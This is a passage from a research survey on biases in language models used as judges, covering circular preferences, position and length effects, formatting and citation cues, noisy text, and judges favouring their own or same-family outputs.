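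Randomness and the order of the answers only partly explain circular preferences. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were also circular on some prompts where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria can shift between comparisons. It might choose A over B for detail, B over C for clarity, and C over A for originality. Telling the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased the number of circular preferences.

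Intransitivity matters most for a leaderboard that compares every model with a single baseline, as AlpacaEval does. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only four kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every model with every other one gave a ranking slightly closer to people's votes on Chatbot Arena. With a correction for length in both rankings, tau rose from 0.82 to 0.86, and the number of model pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13 out of 190.

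Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found circles in 7.6% of cases for Llama 3 70B and 10.8% for the 8B version. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted a set of five responses as inconsistent if any three of them were, which happened in 15.2% of sets for Llama 3.1 70B and 24.3% for GPT-4o. Each set contains ten groups of three, so if the inconsistencies were spread evenly, only about 2% to 3% of those groups would be inconsistent.

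Most of the cases in Wang and colleagues' study also involved ties. The judge rated A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. This breaks the formal rule but can be sensible, because A may be better than B, and B better than C, by too little to notice, while the difference between A and C is large enough to see.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes measuring how serious a judge's contradictions are by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make a valid ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, one change is enough. This measure distinguishes a judge that made a single slip from one whose preferences have no order at all, whereas a yes/no count only records whether each set of answers contains a contradiction.

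### Scores that contradict direct comparisons

A response can also win a direct comparison and still get the lower score. Wang and colleagues found that scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with pairwise verdicts on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. Besides reversals, these figures include pairs where two answers had equal scores but one won the comparison, and pairs where the scores differed but the comparison was a tie.

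The proposed remedy uses the judge's probabilities instead of only its final answer. For scores, it averages over a 100-point scale, weighting each score by how likely the judge was to give it. For comparisons, it adds up each response's chances of winning in the two orders and picks the response with the higher total. Suppose the judge gives response A an 80% chance of winning in one order and 45% in the other. The usual rule records a tie because the winner changed, but the remedy picks A.

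With these changes, GPT-4o's conflicts between scores and comparisons fell only from 28.0% to 22.6%, so a coarse scale wasn't the main cause. Inconsistent sets of five fell much further, from 24.3% to 6.0%. Accuracy on comparisons rose less, from 78.7% to 81.5%, and some of that gain may have come simply from breaking ties. A tie earned no credit when the reference label was a win for one side, so breaking ties at random would also have produced some correct answers.

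If pairwise and pointwise judgments disagree, it isn't obvious which to trust. Tripathi and colleagues found that pointwise scores were more stable than pairwise judgments when only the style of an answer changed. They took the answer that a judge model had ranked lower in a pair from MT-Bench and had another model rewrite it to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging and 9% under pointwise scoring.

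Pointwise scores might look steady partly because they are coarse. When two answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well, their scores were identical 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases. Coarseness isn't the whole explanation, because the scores still separated answers that followed the instructions from those that broke them, even when the latter sounded assertive.

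That evidence is strongest for tasks with a right answer. A program can check whether a reply has exactly three paragraphs, and a confident tone shouldn't affect the verdict. But people may well care about tone when choosing which reply they like better, so a judge that changes its verdict after a rewrite could be predicting their preference correctly. Pairwise verdicts also have the advantage, measured by Anand, of changing less when a different model does the judging.

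### Typing errors in the text

Random changes to a text can cause systematic errors in how a model judges it. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation to 3,822 responses about social stereotypes. A typical question describes two named employees on a double shift, one of whom is exhausted by noon, and asks which of them lacked stamina. The judge had to decide whether a response pointed to the first person, the second or neither.

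With typing errors in roughly three words out of ten, the share of changed verdicts ranged from 1.2% for Gemma-4-12B to 10.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The direction of the changes was very uneven for the weaker judges:

| Judge | From "neither" to naming a person | From naming a person to "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

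Llama answered "neither" for 55% of the responses on the clean text, so the imbalance isn't due to a shortage of verdicts that could change to "neither". The errors changed about 11% of its "neither" verdicts and only 0.1% of the others. When Ryu and colleagues combined all three kinds of noise, changes towards naming a person outnumbered the reverse on 41 of the 42 underlying questions and equalled them on the other.

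Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole response to conclude that it favours nobody, while a readable fragment can be enough to point to one person. The two options differed only in the names, so Llama may also have had trouble matching misspelled names to the right person. In either case, a larger sample of messy text would make the estimate of bias more precise but would still overstate it.

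About 2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts changed under every kind of noise, and the changes were nearly balanced. Some of them may be ordinary run-to-run variation, because the researchers used GPT-5.4 through a company's service, while they ran all the other judges themselves with randomness switched off.

This task cannot show whether typing errors would make a judge rate an answer as less likeable or less novel. The risk is greatest when one text in a comparison has more errors than the other, as when hurried human writing is compared with a chatbot's clean prose. A researcher can test for this effect by correcting the spelling in a sample of the texts and checking whether the verdicts shift in one direction.

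## The effect of order, length and surface cues

A judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first, how long each response is, and surface details such as a citation or a bold heading. Researchers test for these effects by changing one feature, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Flip rate and position bias

When a judge compares the same pair in both orders and the winner changes, the pair has flipped.

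Suppose a judge that never calls a tie compares 100 pairs of responses in both orders, and its choice of response flips with the order in 30 of them. In each of the 70 stable pairs, the same response wins twice, once from the first position and once from the second, so these pairs give the first position 70 wins. In each flipped pair, the same position wins both times. If the first position wins 24 of the flipped pairs and the second wins 6, the first position has 70 + 48 = 118 wins out of 200, or 59%. If the flipped pairs split 15 and 15, it has 70 + 30 = 100 wins, or 50%.

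The flip rate is 30% whether the flips split 24–6 or evenly between those favoring first place and those favoring second. Position bias, measured as the distance between first place's share of wins and 50%, is 9 points with the 24–6 split and zero with the even one, so a judge with no position bias can still give unreliable verdicts on 30 pairs out of 100. Without ties, position bias equals half the difference between the two groups of flips as a share of all pairs, so it can't exceed half the flip rate.

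Position bias distorts a comparison most when one system's answers always come first, because it then favours that system throughout the test. Randomising the order prevents this but doesn't make single verdicts reliable. If a judge's verdict flips when the order is swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a judge that sees one random order is right on half of such pairs. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench and found that, in a single order, they were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs that flipped and 60% to 69% of the stable ones. A verdict that stays the same after a swap is therefore more trustworthy, but it can still easily be wrong.

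### Order effects in 21 judges

Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench for their 21 judges. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. On this scale, the 9 points above would be 0.09. Models from the same family can differ greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, roughly 60 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers also repeated the comparisons three to five times with 17 of the judges, six of which appear in the table. The last column shows how often a single run on MT-Bench matched the judge's own majority verdict.

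| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Agreement with own majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 97.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 99.5% |

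Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most repeatable judges but also had the most position bias. A developer who only reran the same prompts would have thought they were the most reliable of the group.

MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often as Qwen 3 8B but had about a tenth of its position bias. Many of its flips may be unrelated to order, because its agreement with its own majority implies that two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 11% of the time, compared with 1% or less for Qwen 3 8B.

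The position bias figures call for caution. Qwen 3 8B's 0.192 is about twice the maximum that its flip rate would allow without ties, and 9 of the 17 judges exceed that maximum. Ties may be the reason, because if a tie counts as first place not winning, a judge that often calls ties will look biased even if it treats both places alike. The figures also don't show which place a judge favours. The flip rates are easier to interpret, and they confirm a large order effect for Qwen 3 8B, since random variation can explain very few of its flips.

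Order mattered more on harder questions for most judges. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their July 2026 audit. On the misleading answers of LLMBar, the flip rate fell from 32.0% for the small Qwen3-1.7B to between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models, the strongest judges in that test. Across eight judges, accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.96. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped can be right in only one of the two orders. With a flip rate of 32%, a judge's accuracy averaged over both orders can't exceed 84%.

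### The effect of layout and task

A judge may favour different positions in different prompts. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The summaries in each pair were nearly equal in length, and the judges had to pick a winner. The judges flipped their verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs.

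The direction of the flips depended on where the article appeared in the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52.3% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1.0%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7.2% and 25.5%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A correction for first-place bias that works with one layout could therefore make results worse with another.

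In this study, the flipped pairs were hardly more similar in wording or structure than the stable ones. Close contests could still explain some flips, since two differently worded summaries can be equally good. Letting the judges call a tie didn't reliably make them more consistent. Verdicts often changed between a win and a tie, and the total share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six of the eight combinations. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a tie, but having the option raised the share of its verdicts favoring the summary shown first from 75.6% to 84.5% in the layout with the article first.

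Zarei and colleagues had judges compare summaries on one criterion at a time. Inconsistency fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could call ties and analysed the summaries before comparing them. But the judges then named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were consistent ties. The researchers collected no human verdicts, so it is unclear whether people would have called those ties too.

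The effect of order on a model's verdicts in one task does not reliably predict its effect in another. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 summary comparisons in which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one. On MT-Bench's chat answers, the same model's position bias was only 0.041.

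A test with identical answers can miss position bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges two copies of the same response and measured position bias of at most 0.04. But a judge can recognise two copies and call a tie, yet still be swayed by order when the answers differ. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges called a tie on every pair of identical plain answers, and order affected their verdicts only when one of the two answers had formatting that looked like citations.

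### Citations, majorities and emotional tone

CALM, a benchmark that Ye and colleagues published in 2025, tests for twelve biases in LLM judges. It starts with a question and two responses, one known to be better. It then adds a cue, such as a made-up citation, and checks whether the judge changes its verdict.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran nine of these tests and three of its own on seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model takes a question with a fixed set of answers, such as "A is better" and "B is better", and returns a probability for each without writing any text. Most are language models with extra training for this purpose. Perplexity Decider, for example, is Qwen3.8-27B with its text output replaced by a component that scores the options.

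Some verdicts change when a judge receives the same prompt again, so the researchers subtracted those changes. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts when the responses swapped places and 9% when the prompt was repeated unchanged, which leaves an order effect of 6 percentage points. The table gives these net changes per 100 verdicts.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
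|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse response | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Famous model named as author of the worse response | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |
| Made-up citation on the worse response | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Made-up citation on the better response | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Padding on the worse response | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
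| Padding on the better response | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Emotional rewrite of either response | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |

Order, claims of majority support and famous names barely affected the LLM judges of 2026, but citations affected them strongly, nearly always turning them against the response that had one. The judges' median accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the worse response had the citation, and fell to 31% when the better response had it. A test that added citations only to worse responses would have made this bias look like better judgement.

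The judges may also be right to distrust these citations, because GPT-4-Turbo invented them. Some are absurd, such as one in an answer about the stages of a bird's life that credits Nelson Mandela with saying that the bird leaves its nest. Without a test that uses real sources, it is hard to tell whether the judges object to citations in general or only to fabricated ones.

The evidence on emotional tone has a similar problem. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better response to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, median accuracy fell from 97% to 30% for the 2026 LLM judges and from 99% to 42% for the typed decision models. Both responses in each pair were correct, and the better one was originally chosen for its clarity and coherence. An angry explanation of an arithmetic problem may well be less clear, and many people would like it less. Nobody asked people to judge the rewritten pairs, so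 the drop in accuracy shows that tone affects the verdicts but not that the new verdicts are wrong.

Some tests add a sentence claiming a majority opinion, such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question." A judge trying to predict human preference should use such a claim if it is true. But these claims were invented, and CALM's prompt asks for a judgement of quality, so following them is a mistake. They changed 26 of every 100 verdicts for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef, another typed decision model, but only 6 for Qwen3.8-27B, on which both are built. Both typed decision models had extra training and skip the written explanation. Either could cause the difference, and the experiment can't separate the two.

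A typical LLM judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much per verdict as a typed decision model and took six times as long. The typed models' probabilities also give some indication of which verdicts cues are likely to change. In most of the tests, cues changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better response, which overturned even confident verdicts. Averaging a model's probabilities over both orders removes its position bias but doubles the price.

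Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used these probabilities to decide when a more expensive judge was needed. They accepted confident verdicts from Jev, one of the eight typed decision models, and sent the other pairs to a judge that reasons before answering. On 1,610 pairs, this method was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for every pair and cost 41% as much. It worked less well on responses with a misleading style and on prose with no reference answer, both common in tests of human preference.

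These cues still affect judgments of creativity when models are asked about it separately. When Lukassen and colleagues asked the typed decision models about six criteria one at a time, a made-up citation lowered a response's chance of winning on creativity by 8 to 12 points, almost as much as on accuracy. An emotional rewrite lowered it by 14 points on creativity and by 22 to 26 on the other five criteria.

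### Does length still matter?

Norman and colleagues conclude that length has little effect on modern judges. The correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested. In their audit, Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless text to LLMBar answers and reported an effect of 54.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for the MiniMax models. These percentages are most likely the share of verdicts that changed, but the paper doesn't give the formula.

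Both results could be right because they measure different things. The correlation shows whether longer answers tend to win among answers that already differ in many ways, while the padding test shows what happens when one answer gets longer and nothing else changes. If padding changes 20 verdicts out of 100, 10 in favour of the padded answer and 10 against it, the measured effect is 20%, even though the judge has no overall preference for longer or shorter text.

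A judge can also reward useful detail while penalizing filler. In ordinary answers, extra length often adds information, which a good judge should reward. Padding adds no information, and the LLM judges of 2026 mostly marked it down in the CALM tests. Their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better response was padded. Among existing answers, rewarding detail and penalizing filler could cancel out and leave a correlation with length near zero.

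However, other researchers have found a clear correlation between a summary's length and whether it wins. When Zarei and colleagues had four models write summaries without strict control of length, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons with a winner, and the correlation was about 0.25. After the models revised their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target word count, the longer summary won only 57% of the time. Shortening a summary also removes facts, so this drop doesn't isolate the effect of length.

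The correlations on MT-Bench are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, even a judge that ignored length would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance. The 21 judges saw the same pairs, so their chance errors would be similar, but it is still odd that every value is so close to zero. The calculation may have cancelled part of the effect, for example when it combined the two orders. Until someone checks this, the result is weak evidence that length no longer matters.

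Judges also differ in which way they lean. Soumik expanded 50 answers to almost three times their length without intending to make them better. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Lean towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

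With 50 pairs, the two negative scores may be noise. All five judges chose a complete answer over a cut-off copy 88% to 100% of the time, so they usually favoured length when it was useful. Reward models can also favour either longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model rewarded wordy answers to maths questions, while some of the best recent ones penalised them.

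### When people prefer longer answers too

People often favour longer answers, so a judge that also favours them may be predicting human preference correctly. In the data-science comparisons by Sun and colleagues, people chose the report with more pages even more often than the judges did. Removing the judges' preference for length in those comparisons could make them worse at predicting people's choices.

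*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges that read images as well as text, measures length bias in a way that allows for how often people prefer the longer answer. It subtracts the judge's accuracy when people prefer the shorter answer from its accuracy when they prefer the longer one. Suppose people prefer the longer answer on 65% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them 80% of the time whether they prefer the longer or the shorter one. The judge will pick the longer answer on 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59% of pairs, but its length bias is zero. If its accuracy were 90% when people preferred the longer answer and 60% when they preferred the shorter one, the bias would be 30 percentage points.

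Some judges seem to value length more than people do. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a correction that estimates how much length contributes to a model's win rate and removes that part. The corrected win rates matched the ranking from Chatbot Arena votes better than the uncorrected ones. The paper also cites evidence that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, so correcting for length can also remove credit for useful content.

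### Bullet points and bold headings

Soumik found that formatting, which CALM does not test, affected judges more than length or order did. The judges compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with features such as headings, bullet points and bold text. The score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for plain prose, averaged over both orders. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

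Two people also compared 30 of these pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, people's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, a range that includes the 73% judge but not the 97% one.

A developer could remove all formatting before judging, which would stop a model from winning just by adding bullet points. But if users will see the formatted answers, the judge would no longer be comparing what they see, and its verdicts would not reflect any human preference for clear headings.

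## Favouring one's own or machine-written text

A judge can also favour a text because of its source. If GPT-4 picks a product description by GPT-4 over one by a person, it might be favouring its own output, the output of its model family (here, OpenAI's GPT models), or machine-written text in general. This comparison alone can't separate these effects. A general preference for machine-written text would help a description by another company's model just as much. A preference for the family would help GPT-3.5's description but not the other company's, and self-preference would help only GPT-4's.

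### A shared taste for machine-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of products, research papers and films, and had five models write their own versions. Each model then chose between the human version and each machine version, so it judged other models' writing as well as its own. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time.

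Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the published counts to check whether the models also favoured their own writing. The analysis adjusts for how much all the judges liked each writer's text and how much each judge liked machine-written text in general. Any extra votes a model still gives its own text count as self-preference, which came to 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The judge that most liked a writer's text was the writer's own model in only 4 of 15 cases, and chance alone would produce about 3.

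The test would almost certainly have detected a 5-point effect but could have missed a 3-point one. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result is relevant to its business, though anyone can recompute it from the public data.

Other tests also suggest that model judges generally prefer machine-written text. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), judges preferred machine-written summaries to human ones even when a different, smaller model had written them. The preference was stronger when the two summaries overlapped less. Llama 3.3's near-perfect scores for other models' stories are consistent with this pattern.

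### Why voting for oneself proves little

If a judge's own answers are better than the alternatives on 80 questions out of 100, it should choose them 80 times. A high rate of choosing its own answers is therefore evidence of bias only if a separate measure shows how often they were better.

Zheng and colleagues tentatively reported self-preference in 2023, and Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied it in detail in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared their own summaries of news articles with those of people and of the other two models. For every pair of models, the average probabilities that the two gave to their own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries 70% against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 40% against GPT-4's, the total is 110%, so at least one of them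 must be overrating its own. This method detects overrating without human labels but doesn't explain it. Each model may simply write the kind of summary that it rates highly.

The researchers suspected that the models recognised their own writing. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so over 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them, and the same relationship held for models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length.

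This is suggestive, but the training may have affected the verdicts directly. For both the recognition question and the quality question, the model is given two summaries and must choose one, so a model trained to pick its own summary for one question might also do so for the other. The training also made the models more confident in their choices generally. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

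### The substitute-answer test

One way to exclude cases where a judge rightly prefers its own answer is to look only at questions on which that answer is worse than the alternative. Every choice of its own answer is then a mistake. But a model that can't solve a maths problem will probably also struggle to tell which of two solutions is right, so some of these mistakes have nothing to do with who wrote the answers.

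Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how many mistakes to expect anyway:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is inferior to a reference answer from another model.
2. Record how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer.
3. Replace that answer with one from a third model that is also inferior to the reference, and record the vote again.
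4. Subtract the second figure from the first.

If a judge votes for its own inferior answers 40% of the time and for the substitutes written by others 35% of the time, only 5 percentage points are self-preference. The other 35 are mistakes it would have made whoever wrote the answer.

The researchers reran four earlier studies with this control. The table averages their published results over the judges in each task. A negative figure means judges voted for the substitutes more often than for their own answers.

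| Task | Judges | Votes for own inferior answer | Left after subtracting votes for substitutes | Judges with significant self-preference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 | 39% | 2.0 points | 2 |
| General knowledge | 11 | 49% | 6.9 points | 7 |
| Code | 11 | 33% | 4.4 points | 7 |
| Open-ended chat | 8 | 38% | 6.6 points | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 35% | 11.0 points | 3 |
| Translation | 3 | 32% | 4.8 points | 3 |
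| Reading comprehension | 3 | 33% | −2.5 points | 1 |
| News summaries | 4 | 48% | −20.7 points | 0 |

(For news summaries, the four are GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on two datasets each.)

Self-preference remained significant in 28 of the 54 cases. The abstract and the introduction describe the paper's best-known figure, 89.6%, differently. The abstract implies that those 28 cases contain 89.6% of all the self-preference, while the introduction attributes 89.6% of it to the judges' general uncertainty. The tables support the introduction. The percentage reductions average 89.6% across all cases except the four on news summaries, so about a tenth of the original measure was left.

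That figure of one tenth can make the bias seem smaller than it is. The original measure counts every vote for an inferior answer, including ordinary mistakes, and the average combines judges that favour their own answers with judges that disfavour them. On general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B disfavoured its own by 13.

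In the rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' study, most of the substitute summaries came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. The test checks that the judge's own summary and the substitute both lose to the reference, but not that they lose by the same amount. If the newer models' summaries were better, a fair judge would have voted for them more often, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were biased against their own summaries.

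The same problem can inflate the measured self-preference of strong judges, because their wrong answers may be more convincing than a weaker model's. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the two substitute models closest to the judge in accuracy, Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference on mathematics, code and general knowledge fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 11.6 to 3.9.

A further test used substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. This rules out that the judge votes for its own response only because it repeats its original mistake. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points and Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8, though most of the other judges showed no self-preference. Something about the way a few large models explain an answer therefore seems to make them more likely to vote for their own.

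### Answers to doctors' questions

Newer models also rank their own answers higher than other judges do. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

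The table shows how often each answer beat its competitors, first in the ranking made by the model that wrote it and then in the outside judges' rankings. The outside figures follow from the other two columns, because moving up one place in a list of eight means beating one more of the seven competitors.

| Judge | Own answer wins, own ranking | Same answer wins, outside judges | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
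| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 86% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 62% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 48% | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74% | 56% | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 47% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 14% | 0.32 |

Opus picks its own answer almost every time, but the other models mostly agree with that choice. GPT-5.6 Sol picks its own answer less often, but its bias is three times as large as Opus's. The Qwen judges also place their own answers higher than any other judge does, although counting only wins would make them appear to favour themselves little.

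Hiding the writers' names did not prevent the bias. On 200 of the questions, the bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference either. In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.5 to 0.6 places.

The study has no substitute answers, so it can't show whether a model favours its own text or its own opinions. If GPT-5.6 Sol favours a certain drug as the first treatment, it will recommend that drug and then give high ranks to answers that recommend it. The drug might in fact be the best choice. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whether the outside judges' rankings are closer to an expert's than the model's own.

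### Favour for the same model family

The medical study also suggests that much of this favour extends to sibling models. On average, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues don't treat this as a separate family effect, because the average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. But if this figure and the 1.22 are both simple averages, they imply that judges ranked their own answers about 1.4 places higher, and their sibling's about 1.2 places higher, than judges from other families did.

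*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour text from their own model family. Judges from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers to 194 chat prompts, and no judge scored its own text.

All four judges favoured answers from their own model family. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points in both cases. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing different judges on the same answers is fairer than comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, which mostly reflects answer quality. That second measure made the Qwen judge seem strongly biased and the Yi judge hardly biased at all, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's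 the weakest.

Differences in quality don't seem to explain the favouritism. It barely changed after controlling for two people's verdicts on some of the same pairs, although those people agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they read. The judges also changed their verdicts on 55% of pairs when the order was swapped. Awuni and colleagues scored these pairs as draws, which may have hidden some of the favouritism.

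Not every test finds that judges favour their own text or that of models from the same family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges gave models from their own family slightly higher win rates than the other judges did (by 3.8 and 2.6 points), but a Qwen judge gave its family a lower one (by 2.8 points). On summaries of nearly equal length, Zarei and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B scored its own work within 1.5 points of the other judges' scores, though their test could have missed a small bias.

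*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest spread in self-preference. The team, which is not the one that audited judges on LLMBar, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that two outside models had scored as about equal. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat leaned most towards its own answers (31 points), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned most away from its own (23 points).

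These apparent biases may partly reflect differences in the quality of the answers. If the two outside models overrated Claude's answers, a fair judge would often have picked the other answer, and the method would have recorded that as Claude's bias against its own answers. Comparing Claude's verdicts with other judges' verdicts on the same pairs would have guarded against this.

### When a label names the author

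Telling a judge who wrote a text can change its score even if the text stays the same. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

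The researchers then labelled selections as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by an average of 0.53 points for originality and 0.43 overall. The true author had no detectable effect on scores. Most judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

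The result partly held for full research proposals scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

This seems to conflict with the medical study, where showing names slightly weakened the bias. But the labels in that study were model names, and a model may not be able to identify its own. The judges in that study also ranked eight answers side by side, whereas Chae and colleagues showed their judges one selection at a time, so a label could have more effect on the score.

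The effect of a named author can also depend on the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini rated a different text lower under a rival's label. A test with only one or two texts could therefore find a bias in either direction.

### Recognition or familiarity

Researchers have proposed two main causes of self-preference. One is recognition, in which the judge favours a text because it identifies the text as its own. The other is familiarity, in which the judge favours text it can easily predict, and its own text is the most predictable to it.

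If judges favour their own text because they recognise it, those that recognise it better should be more biased, and a false label should shift the bias towards whichever text is labelled as theirs. They should favour a sibling model's text only slightly, unless they mistake it for their own. If they favour their own text because it is familiar, they should favour a sibling's text nearly as much and predictable text by anyone to some extent, and labels shouldn't affect the bias.

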